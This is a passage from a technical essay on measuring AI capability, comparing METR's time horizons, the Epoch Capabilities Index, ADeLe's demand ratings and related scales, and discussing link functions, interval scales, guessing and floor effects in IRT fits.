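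METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because the people it times know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the ratios between models would stay the same. Errors that affect only some tasks can change those ratios. For example, if METR overestimated the times for only the longest tasks, the best models' horizons would be too long relative to other models' horizons.

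#### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The time horizon also depends on the assumption that difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The analysis used IRT and a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI.

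The curve was close to straight for most lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was therefore not much harder for AI models than one that takes two minutes. A small gain in capability can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is a 15-fold increase, or almost four doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's corrected horizons also did better in cross-validation, which checks estimates against results left out of the fit.

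*BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from AI models' results on several benchmarks, using the two-parameter IRT model, and then converts difficulty into human time. In its data, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. The method can therefore estimate how long people would need for the tasks in a new benchmark without timing anyone, provided that AI models have attempted them.

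The conversion is only as accurate as that straight line. If Fithian's flat stretch also exists in the new benchmark, the method will not be able to distinguish 2-minute tasks from 30-minute ones, because models will perform almost equally well on both. Timing a few people on tasks in that range would be a useful check.

#### METR's November update and the MCI

METR published the MCI in the same post as an update to its time-horizon work, but it models the two separately. In that post, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

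A task's length is only part of what makes it hard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's update to the plot added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

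Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by having a computer check millions of answers. This is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear. A programming task and a design task may each take a person two days but differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A scale based only on human time puts them at the same point, whereas an IRT fit would separate them if enough models had attempted both.

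### Difficulty rated in advance

Zhou and colleagues took a third approach. They object that IRT parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks are in the data. Their alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates what each question requires before any AI model is scored on it.

Each of its 18 scales has a rubric that describes every level from 0 to "5+" and gives three example questions per level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are Volume, which reflects how much work a question involves, and Atypicality, which reflects how unusual the question is and so how unlikely a model is to have memorised it. For most fields of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

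The same question can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, you have to understand that she still believes it is in the basket. This question could be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten additions have the same level of quantitative reasoning as a single one, and their extra difficulty appears under Volume.

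A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared a sample of these with human ratings and found good agreement.

#### From ratings to ability scores

To measure an AI model's ability on one scale, the researchers select the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The ECI links capability and difficulty in the same way, but here the difficulties are already known from the ratings, so only the ability and the slope have to be estimated.

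The result is a profile of 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. Comparing the averages would predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

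Profiles can also show where an improvement came from. Among the 15 language models in the original study, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logic, mathematics and social understanding. On a single index, both kinds of improvement would appear as a higher score.

Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. They divide benchmarks by subject, which is coarser than ADeLe's ratings, which can separate several demands within one question. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a general ECI of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

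#### How far the ratings can be trusted

Because the ratings are made in advance, one model's results cannot affect another's score. A model that had trained on the questions would inflate only its own scores, whereas in the ECI it could shift other models' scores too. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a 2026 follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, lists as an advantage over the ECI that adding models leaves existing scores unchanged.

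The scores depend on the rater instead. A different language model or a reworded rubric could change the difficulty levels of thousands of questions at once. Agreement with human raters makes a large error less likely, but people could also misjudge what is hard for AI.

A better test of the ratings is whether they can predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions based on the ratings were at least as good as those of methods that work directly from the question text, with the greatest advantage on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. This is strong evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, cannot be used to predict which problems the model will miss.

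The evidence for the ability scores is weaker because they compress the ratings. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. It will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its ability in natural sciences is too low. But the question's highest level is in formal sciences, so the failure lowers the model's formal sciences score and doesn't affect its natural sciences score.

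The most serious problem for the newest models is that ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5. The follow-up covers 21 models, and on every group of scales at least one has an ability above 5. Such scores are extrapolated from questions that the model nearly always gets right. If a curve has a slope of 2 logits per level, a model that gets 98% of level-5 questions right has an ability of 6.9, and one that gets 99% has an ability of 7.3. A few ambiguous questions could easily account for that difference.

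ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, so researchers could define a level 6 and write questions for it. Until they do, ADeLe will separate the best models poorly, as any saturated benchmark does. It also covers only text questions answered without tools, and the follow-up has no results for Claude models. It is therefore better suited to explaining what a model can do than to ranking the current leaders.

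One of ADeLe's 18 scales, Volume, also uses human time. Above the lowest levels, each level means about ten times as much work for a competent person as the level before, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. Models' abilities on this scale have risen in a roughly straight line, so the length of task they can handle has grown exponentially. This agrees with METR's trend, although METR measures how long people take and ADeLe relies on a language model's ratings.

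### The methods side by side

The methods also differ in the data they need. An index like the ECI can use published average scores, so it can include old models that nobody will test again. METR needs measured or estimated human completion times for every task, and ADeLe needs the questions and each model's answers.

| Method | What it uses | What sets difficulty | Unit | What can change an old score |
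|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Average scores on whole benchmarks, from many testers | Scores of all the models in the fit | Points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | A refit with new models or benchmarks |
| Progress Index | Results of Artificial Analysis' own evaluations | Scores of the models it tests | Points on one continuous scale | A refit of the difficulties |
| METR's time horizon | Success on individual tasks | Time people take, or experts' estimates | Human working time | New tasks or corrected times |
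| BRIDGE | AI models' results on tasks from several benchmarks | The models' results, which it converts into human time | Human working time | A refit or a new conversion |
| ADeLe | Answers to individual questions | Ratings on 18 written scales | Levels, with no question above 5 so far | New ratings, or new questions that the model takes |

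## Whether equal point gaps mean equal gains

Points, hours and levels do not all allow the same arithmetic. A two-hour time horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but a model at 160 on the ECI is not twice as capable as one at 80. It is harder to say whether a 10-point gain means the same at 100 as at 160. Researchers have argued for decades over an equivalent question about school and intelligence tests.

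### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Temperature illustrates three kinds of scale. Without a thermometer, you can put three cups of water in order from coolest to hottest. That ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the cups but not the size of the temperature differences between them.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences stand for equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary. Warming water from 10°C to 20°C is the same change in temperature as warming it from 20°C to 30°C. In Fahrenheit the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86 degrees, so the two steps are still equal. But it makes no sense to call water at 20°C twice as hot as water at 10°C, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit, where 68 is not twice 50.

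Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. The same two temperatures are 283 and 293 kelvins, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

The ECI's zero and unit are conventions, like those of Celsius, so a percentage difference between two ECI scores has no meaning. GPT-5 is at 150 on the ECI and at about 2.65 in the raw units of the 2025 paper. A score 10% higher would be 165 on the ECI, but 10% higher in raw units is 2.92, which converts to only about 157 ECI points.

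Other researchers set the zero point differently. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at zero, so its scale can't express how much better another model is than that version as a percentage.

Converting raw units to ECI points preserves the ratios between gaps. The gap between GPT-4 and o1 is 0.68 raw units, which is 1.8 times the gap of 0.37 between o1 and GPT-5, and the ratio is the same in ECI points. This shows only that the two scales agree with each other, since both could misrepresent the real distances in the same way.

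### Equal in what sense

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would quadruple the horizon, adding 3 hours for a model that starts at 1 hour and 12 hours for one that starts at 4.

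In the index's equation, equal point gaps on a given benchmark multiply the odds of the expected score by the same factor. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1 per point, a 10-point gain adds one logit, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. This is true from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, whether the benchmark is easy or hard. Calling those two gains equally impressive also assumes that equal changes in odds are equal changes in capability.

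### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes even the narrower claim that the distances between models are a finding. He accepts that an arbitrary zero and unit do no harm. His argument has four steps:

1. Scores do not contain distances. The link function, the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score, supplies them.
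2. Other link functions fit the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve.
3. The calculation needs every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, apart from its position and steepness, and this is doubtful.
4. Without a shared shape, the scores identify only the order of the models.

#### The same scores on four curves

Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, each model is about one logit above the one before. On a straight line, the steps between models are proportional to the differences in score, which shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7.

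The next table adds two more curves. The normal curve is also S-shaped but gets close to its floor and ceiling sooner. The Gompertz curve is lopsided, leaving the floor abruptly and approaching the ceiling slowly. Each column counts the rise from 50% to 73% as one unit.

| Rise in score | Straight line | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
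| 73% to 88% | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.21 |

If a developer released these models a year apart, the same scores would make progress look steady on the logistic curve, slowing on the straight line and the normal curve, and accelerating on the Gompertz curve.

#### How well a straight line fits

Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score rises roughly linearly with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. They expected smooth transitions at the floor and ceiling, so they approximated the relationship with an S-shaped curve. They also pointed out that benchmark scores tend to follow such a curve over time and as developers use more computing power.

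As a check, the index was refitted with a clipped straight line, which stays at 0%, rises at a constant rate and then stays at 100%. This line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.868), against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Two other measures of fit, the AIC and BIC, were each 18 points better for the logistic curve. A difference of that size would usually be strong evidence, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally large. Errors in benchmark scores are neither, so the test doesn't settle which curve is right.

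A straight line and a logistic curve are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide in the middle of the score range. A line that meets the logistic curve at 20%, 50% and 80% stays within two percentage points of it between those scores, while actual scores typically differ from the curve by about ten points. The two separate only near 0% and 100%. Where the line reaches 100%, the logistic curve is at 91%.

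The post *a benchmark is a sensor* reports that an S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the benchmarks examined fairly well, although the noise is harder to describe near the floor and ceiling. In its simplified version of the index, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. A straight line with the curve's slope at 50% would instead put a score of 95% at about 170. The 4-point margin doesn't cover this difference because it is calculated on the assumption that the curve is logistic.

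With enough data, it is possible to tell which curve fits better. Chess ratings once used the normal curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted. Chess officials adopted the logistic curve because its fatter tails matched the rate of upsets better. AI benchmarks provide far fewer results at the extremes, and those results are noisier, so it is harder to tell which curve fits them.

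#### Whether all benchmarks share a curve

The ECI gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope but uses the same shape of curve to relate capability to score on all of them. It therefore assumes that on any given benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Nobody has a theory of why this should be true of science questions, programming tasks and visual puzzles alike.

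Equal point gaps can mean unequal gains on a benchmark with two clusters of tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1.

| Capability | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25% | |
| −1 | 45% | 20 points |
| 1 | 55% | 10 points |
| 3 | 75% | 20 points |

Capability rises by two units each time, but the score rises more slowly in the middle because a model that has mastered the easy tasks must improve a lot before it can do many of the hard ones. Converting these averages with a single logistic curve would make progress appear to slow by more than half in the middle and then recover.

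If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in order fits equally well, as long as the curves change to match. Mokken scaling, a method psychologists use for this case, could establish that GPT-5 is above o1 and o1 above GPT-4, but not which gap is larger.

### What overlapping benchmarks can settle

The argument depends mainly on the doubt about whether benchmarks' curves have the same shape. If they do, the scores can reveal distances even when nobody knows what that shape is. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) explains this with conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s that compares two gaps by finding what offsets them.

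Suppose three models take an easy and a hard benchmark that have the same unknown curve and the same slope.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| F | 40% | not tested |
| G | 70% | 40% |
| H | not tested | 70% |

Model F scores the same on the easy benchmark as model G does on the hard one, so G is as far above F as the hard benchmark is above the easy one. G scores the same on the easy benchmark as model H does on the hard one, so H is above G by the same distance. The two gaps are equal whether the curve relating capability to score is logistic, straight or lopsided.

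A common argument in educational testing is that IRT scores are only ordinal, because any rescaling that preserves order can fit the data equally well. Ballou replies that such a rescaling discards information, because the new scores no longer show that the same change of questions offsets both gaps.

#### Why the conditions are hard to meet

The simplest version of the theory requires that if one benchmark is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. The ECI's benchmarks don't always meet this condition. ARC-AGI, for example, is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150, because its curve is steeper.

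Some specialists therefore accept interval scales only from the Rasch model, an IRT model in which all slopes are equal. Ballou thinks this is too strict. A more general theorem allows slopes to differ, but it requires even more structure in the data.

Borsboom and Zand Scholten, in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), argue that the Rasch model could in principle give conjoint measurement, but that fitting the model does not guarantee it. The results also have to show the required pattern.

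Noise makes that pattern hard to check. In the example, the 40% and 70% scores put G about 1.25 units above F. A ten-point error in F's score would change that gap by about a third. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes the psychologist Norman Cliff, who found the evidence for interval scales in human testing unconvincing because of the amount of error. Human tests often have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most model-benchmark pairs have no score.

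AI researchers have begun to fit Rasch models to individual tasks. *Messier* (2026) did this using results from many agent benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 AI models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI's ranking. It compared rankings rather than values because the two indices use different benchmarks. The result therefore supports the order in which the ECI ranks models, but not the sizes of the gaps between their scores.

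Lewis argues that even on a perfect Rasch scale, where equal steps are equal changes in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, general capability could rise faster or slower than those odds. Running speed has the same limitation as a measure of football ability. It has a true ratio scale, and faster players are better on average, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better.

### Benchmarks made for the models of their day

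Lewis also objects that designers choose benchmark tasks that current models, or those expected soon, can partly do, because a benchmark is useful only if it distinguishes between models. The scale used to measure each period's models therefore depends partly on those models.

An index of ranks would show this dependence most clearly, because the measured pace of progress would depend on the release schedule. If a company released one large upgrade, the top rank would rise by one place, but the same improvement released as 100 small upgrades would raise it by 100.

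The ECI is partly protected against the equivalent problem with benchmarks, because the fit can correct for steeper slopes in new benchmarks. But the correction depends on having models tested on both old and new benchmarks, and on where those models score.

Suppose we test one model on two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. The table shows how far apart the benchmarks are on the logistic curve and on a straight line that is equally steep at 50%.

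| Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark | Distance on the logistic curve | Distance on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when the linking models have middling scores. When they score near the top of the old benchmark and near the bottom of the new one, the logistic curve makes the distance between the benchmarks over 60% larger. Making a new benchmark much too hard for current models therefore makes the scale depend more on the choice of curve.

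Lewis ran Epoch AI's code and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without regularization, they were about twice as steep. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. Lewis suggests that this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

He rightly calls the evidence far from conclusive. If the newer benchmarks really are steeper, the fit may have corrected for that properly. The older ones could also have low estimated slopes because most models in the data score close to the maximum on them, which leaves little information for estimating a slope.

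#### Two ways to reduce the dependence

One remedy is to fix part of the scale before adding new benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted AI prices, anchors its scale to GPQA Diamond and freezes the set of benchmarks that link older and newer models. Each linking benchmark must have at least ten scores from before 1 July 2024 and ten from after, and the scores of models released after that date must still vary enough. This stops new benchmarks with few results from distorting the older part of the scale. But the newest models' positions still depend on the newest benchmarks, and the method still uses logits.

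*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead bases difficulty on the structure of a problem. A model is given the start of a sequence and has to continue it. The difficulty depends on how much information is needed to describe the pattern, given the part shown, and on how many steps it takes to carry the pattern out. A language model with 14 billion parameters is the fixed reference for both.

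Difficulty is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the pattern, so a 50-bit problem needs about 1,000 times as much search as a 40-bit one. The scale has a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale. Researchers can also use it to set problems of known difficulty before any model can solve them, which they cannot do with IRT.

Across twelve models, performance fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. These results are encouraging for a scale that does not use other models' scores. But a different reference model would give different difficulty estimates in bits, and the test covers only one kind of problem. A doubling of search is a precise unit, but it may not correspond to an equal step in anything else a model does.

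### How much depends on the curve

Lewis considers the choice of link function a relatively minor issue for the ECI. He thinks it affects fine detail, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 is larger than the step from o3 to o3-pro, more than the overall picture. To support this, he replaces each model's ECI with its rank. The ranks and the original values have a correlation of about 0.97, and charts of the two look much alike.

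The correlation shows that the ECI spreads models out fairly evenly, but not that the distances between them are right, because very uneven scales can also correlate strongly with rank. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, even though the gap between consecutive squares grows from 3 to 199. The even spread depends partly on how many models companies happened to release at each level.

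The correlation also doesn't show that the distances between scores can be trusted, because ranks leave those distances out. A broad upward trend would remain under almost any reasonable rescaling, but a claim that progress doubled its speed, or that one release was a bigger step than another, depends on the distances.

The ECI probably lies somewhere between an ordinal and an interval scale. Lewis allows that people can often order large differences even when they cannot measure them. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. In the table of four curves, the same rise in score counted for between 0.31 and 1.21 units. Distortions of that size could easily reverse a comparison between gaps of 5 and 6 ECI points, but not between gaps of 2 and 20.

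### The same dispute over IQ and school tests

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, and the two have similar weaknesses. Designers of traditional IQ tests rank people by how many answers they get right, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the designers made them so. The ECI's distances come from a link function instead of a bell curve.

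Researchers nevertheless treat IQ as an interval scale and often get sensible results. Lewis explains that moderate distortion of the scale does little harm to averages and regressions, and that many conclusions depend only on the direction of a difference. For example, a finding that one group scores higher than another rarely depends on whether every point represents the same difference in ability.

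Specialists still disagree about what IRT achieves, though it was meant to give test scores a sounder basis. In 1975 the psychometrician Frederic Lord replaced the usual ability scale with a nonlinear version that fitted the answers just as well, and he saw no firm reason to prefer either. Joel Michell has argued that conjoint measurement should replace current methods. According to *Measurement Theory*, an online textbook chapter, critics think that taking his argument seriously would halt psychological research.

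#### When older pupils seem to learn less

The closest parallel to the ECI is a test scale that covers many school grades. Each grade takes a different test, and questions shared between neighbouring grades link the tests. Ballou gives average results from an American test series that its publisher first scaled with IRT in 1981.

| Grades | Gain in reading | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 91 | 186 |
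| 2 to 3 | 43 | 67 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 14 |
| 8 to 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 11 to 12 | 5 | 0 |

If equal point gaps on school mathematics tests meant equal gains, pupils would learn far more in second grade than in all the years after fifth grade. The smaller point gains in later grades may instead arise because item response theory (IRT) compresses the top of the scale. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 90% takes the same number of points for an easy question as for a hard one with the same slope, even if the hard one takes much longer to learn. Errors in linking the tests across grades could also contribute, but Ballou found a similar decline in gains in a testing system that drew questions for all grades from one large pool.

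He also asked 108 staff and graduate students in his department which of two pupils has to learn more mathematics to answer all seven questions in their set. One pupil can answer two of seven easy questions, on counting and simple sums. The other can answer two of seven hard ones, on fractions, algebra and solid geometry.

On the IRT scale, both pupils have to learn the same amount. Only 15 people gave that answer, while 47 said the pupil with the hard questions has to learn more, 13 chose the other pupil and 33 thought it impossible to say. The survey was informal, but it tested almost the same intuition as Epoch AI's statement that 10 points are equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If the ECI is compressed in the same way, gains in capability could be growing even when points rise steadily.

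#### What a mild rescaling can do

Ballou then tested how much the choice of scale matters, using mathematics results from 98,760 pupils. He rescaled the scores so that the median pupil gained about the same amount each year. The new scale was a slightly curved version of the old one, and few researchers would have objected to it.

On the original scale, pupils who stayed at the 90th percentile between second and third grade gained 0.95 times as much as pupils who stayed at the 10th. On the new scale they gained 7.9 times as much, even though the pupils' answers and order were the same. An evaluation of teachers based on these gains could have reached very different conclusions depending on the scale. This is strong evidence that two scales can look alike on a chart and still produce very different gains.

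Better data might not produce a single correct scale. Ballou imagines a factory where output depends on how much of the time each worker is working and each machine is running. Suppose three workers are busy 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. Measured in working time, the gap between the second and third workers is twice the gap between the first and second. Conjoint measurement makes the gaps equal, because each worker produces twice as much as the one before on any machine. Both scales are valid, but they measure different properties. METR's time horizon and its logarithm are related in the same way.

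The factory's owner can choose between the scales only by deciding what the numbers are for, and the same is true of test scores. Researchers could tie the scores to an outcome with its own units, such as years of schooling or earnings, and check whether 50 points add as much to that outcome at the bottom of the scale as at the top. But the relationship might be linear for schooling and curved for earnings, in which case equal gaps in points would mean equal gains in schooling but not in earnings.

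## Why scores near zero make early models hard to place

An index that covers several years has to put old and new models on one scale. Designers write most new benchmarks to challenge the latest models, so older models score close to zero on them. The logistic curve is nearly flat near zero, so a tiny difference in score, which may be due to luck, produces a large difference in estimated capability.

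The curve is as flat near 100%, where the newest models score on old benchmarks, as it is near zero. But testers can later give a new model a harder benchmark. They rarely return to a model that its developer has replaced or withdrawn, so an early model's few low scores may remain the only evidence of its capability.

### What one right answer is worth

ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 per ECI point. Suppose a benchmark with these values has 100 questions. Solving the ECI's equation for capability gives the ECI that each score implies on its own. The table uses 0.1% in place of a score of zero, as Epoch AI does, because the logit of zero is infinite.

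| Right answers out of 100 | Implied ECI | Gain from the last right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | |
| 1 | 124 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 127 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 129 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 135 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 145 | 0.2 |

The logit of 1% is −4.60 and the logit of 2% is −3.89. Dividing the difference of 0.70 by the slope gives 3.3 ECI points. Around 50%, one percentage point changes the logit by only 0.04, or 0.2 ECI points. Both numbers are larger on a benchmark with a shallower slope. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, going from 1% to 2% corresponds to almost 9 points.

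Luck affects a model's implied ECI much more at the bottom of the table. A model that should get one question right out of 100 has a 37% chance of getting none, an 18% chance of getting two and an 8% chance of getting three or more. Its implied ECI could easily be 113, 124 or 127. For a model that should get 50 right, luck typically moves the score by five answers, which changes the implied ECI by about one point.

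A score of zero sets only an upper limit on a model's capability. A model that gets 0 out of 100 probably has a true success rate below 3%, which on this benchmark implies an ECI below about 129. The same score is consistent with an ECI of 120, 80 or 20.

### Guessing raises the floor

The floor on a multiple-choice test is above zero because models can guess correctly, and scores from guessing vary by chance. A model that guesses on 200 questions with four options each has an expected score of 25%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200)).

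Testers often rescale such scores so that chance becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 100%:

rescaled score = (score − 25%) / 75%

The division also increases the error, from 3 percentage points to 4. Nearly one in five models that guess at random will score 28% or more, which is at least 4% after rescaling. About half will score 25% or less, which becomes zero or a negative number. If an index counts those scores as 0.1%, two models that are both guessing can be 18 ECI points apart on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, which is almost the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

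Leaving the scores uncorrected causes the opposite error. The logit of 25% is −1.1, so a model that only guesses would appear to be about 5 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty, however weak it really is. Ho and colleagues mention the 25% baseline in a footnote, but their equation's predicted scores range from 0% to 100% on every benchmark. Guessing also affects WinoGrande, the anchor of their scale. Its questions have two options each, so guessing earns 50%, the score that their equation assigns to a capability of 0.

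#### The guessing parameter in school tests

Educational testing has a standard way to deal with this. The three-parameter IRT model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that a very weak pupil gets the question right:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(α(C − D))

With c at 25%, the curve starts at 25% instead of zero and is halfway up at 62.5%. Estimating c is hard because only answers from pupils far below a question's level provide information about it, so psychometricians often fix its value or restrict it to a plausible range. The value of c need not equal one divided by the number of options. Good test writers choose wrong answers that attract people who half understand the subject, so weak pupils can do worse than chance.

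Adding the guessing parameter removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision. The information that remains is the share of correct answers beyond what guessing would produce. If guessing scores 25%, a model halfway up the curve scores 62.5%, of which 37.5 points, or 60%, are above the guessing rate. A model only 1% of the way up scores 25.75%, of which 0.75 points, or about 3%, are above it.

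Early models are hard to place because ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, where guessing hardly helps, are far too difficult for them. Many of the older and easier benchmarks, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, are multiple-choice tests, on which a weak model's score is mostly chance.

### How the two fits treat a low score

The two versions of the ECI, least squares and Bayesian, disagree strongly about how much a score near zero should count. Statisticians measure this as information. If a score were the only evidence about a model, its information would be one divided by the square of the standard error. To a first approximation,

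information = (rise in expected score per point of capability)² / (variance of the score)

The expected score p rises at a rate of αp(1 − p) per unit of capability. This rate is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0099α at 1%, which is about 25 times smaller.

Least squares assumes that the variance is the same for every score, so a score expected at 1% provides only about 1/640 (1/25.25²) as much information as one expected at 50%.

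If luck with individual questions were the only noise, the variance would be proportional to p(1 − p), so it would also shrink near the floor. That would cancel one of the two factors of 25, leaving 1/25.

The Bayesian version's beta distribution has the same kind of variance, so the approximation gives 1/25 for it as well. But the approximation ignores the shape of the distribution, which is very lopsided near zero. The exact formula is

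information = α² p² (1 − p)² φ² × [ψ′(pφ) + ψ′((1 − p)φ)]

where φ = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²), s is the benchmark's noise level and ψ′ is the trigamma function, which grows very quickly as its argument approaches zero. For a noise level of 0.1, the value around which Epoch AI centres its prior, φ is 24. The formula then gives 6.26α² at 50% and 1.05α² at 1%, so the low score has about 1/6 of the information.

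| Expected score | Least squares | If luck were the only noise | Beta distribution, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 41% | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 13% | 36% | 42% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 19% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.4% | 16% |

Least squares nearly discards the lowest scores, while the beta distribution gives them too much weight. Under the beta distribution, the information a score provides hardly falls once the score is below 5%, and it levels off at about 16% of what a score of 50% provides. Taken literally, this means that a model expected to solve one question in a million would still provide about a sixth as much information as a model expected to solve half.

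The extra information comes from differences too small for any ordinary benchmark to measure. When the expected score is 1%, this beta distribution puts more than 40% of actual scores below 0.1%, at values such as 0.05% and 0.003%. On a 100-question benchmark, all of these scores would be zero.

#### Why the clip matters

Epoch AI clips scores at both ends, so every score below 0.001 becomes 0.001. The sensitivity that Tim H reported for scores of 100% should apply to zeros too, because the equation is symmetrical.

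The size of the effect depends on what else is known about the model. If a zero is the model's only score, then with a slope of 0.21 and noise of 0.1, the best estimate puts the model 21 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty. Clipping at 0.0001 instead would put it 23 points below. This change is smaller than the 11 points the logits alone would suggest, because under the beta distribution a model expected to score 1% can happen to score much lower.

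Now suppose the model has four scores near 50% on benchmarks of the same kind, along with six zeros. Changing the clip then moves its estimate by only about half a point. The zeros still affect the estimate, but the scores near 50% affect it more.

Least squares doesn't require clipping, because it can compare an expected score of 0.2% with an actual score of zero. But it has another arbitrary setting, the strength of the regularization penalty, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives as 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) for M models and B benchmarks.

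In an index of 200 models and 50 benchmarks, a model might have only one score, a zero on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The penalty stops the model's estimated capability from falling below −3.3 units. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the estimate would stop at −4.4. The score gives no reason to prefer either value, so the choice of penalty strength determines the result.

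### New benchmarks that no model can do

If every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is as hard to estimate as the capability of a very weak model. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, most scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, cluster near the bottom.

Luck alone can produce the suspected overestimates of difficulty in the newest benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark of 100 questions has a true difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.21, and the best model has a capability of 150. That model should score 1.5% on average. The next table shows the difficulty its result would imply if the slope and the model's capability were known.

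| Right answers | Probability | Implied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 183 |
| 1 | 34% | 172 |
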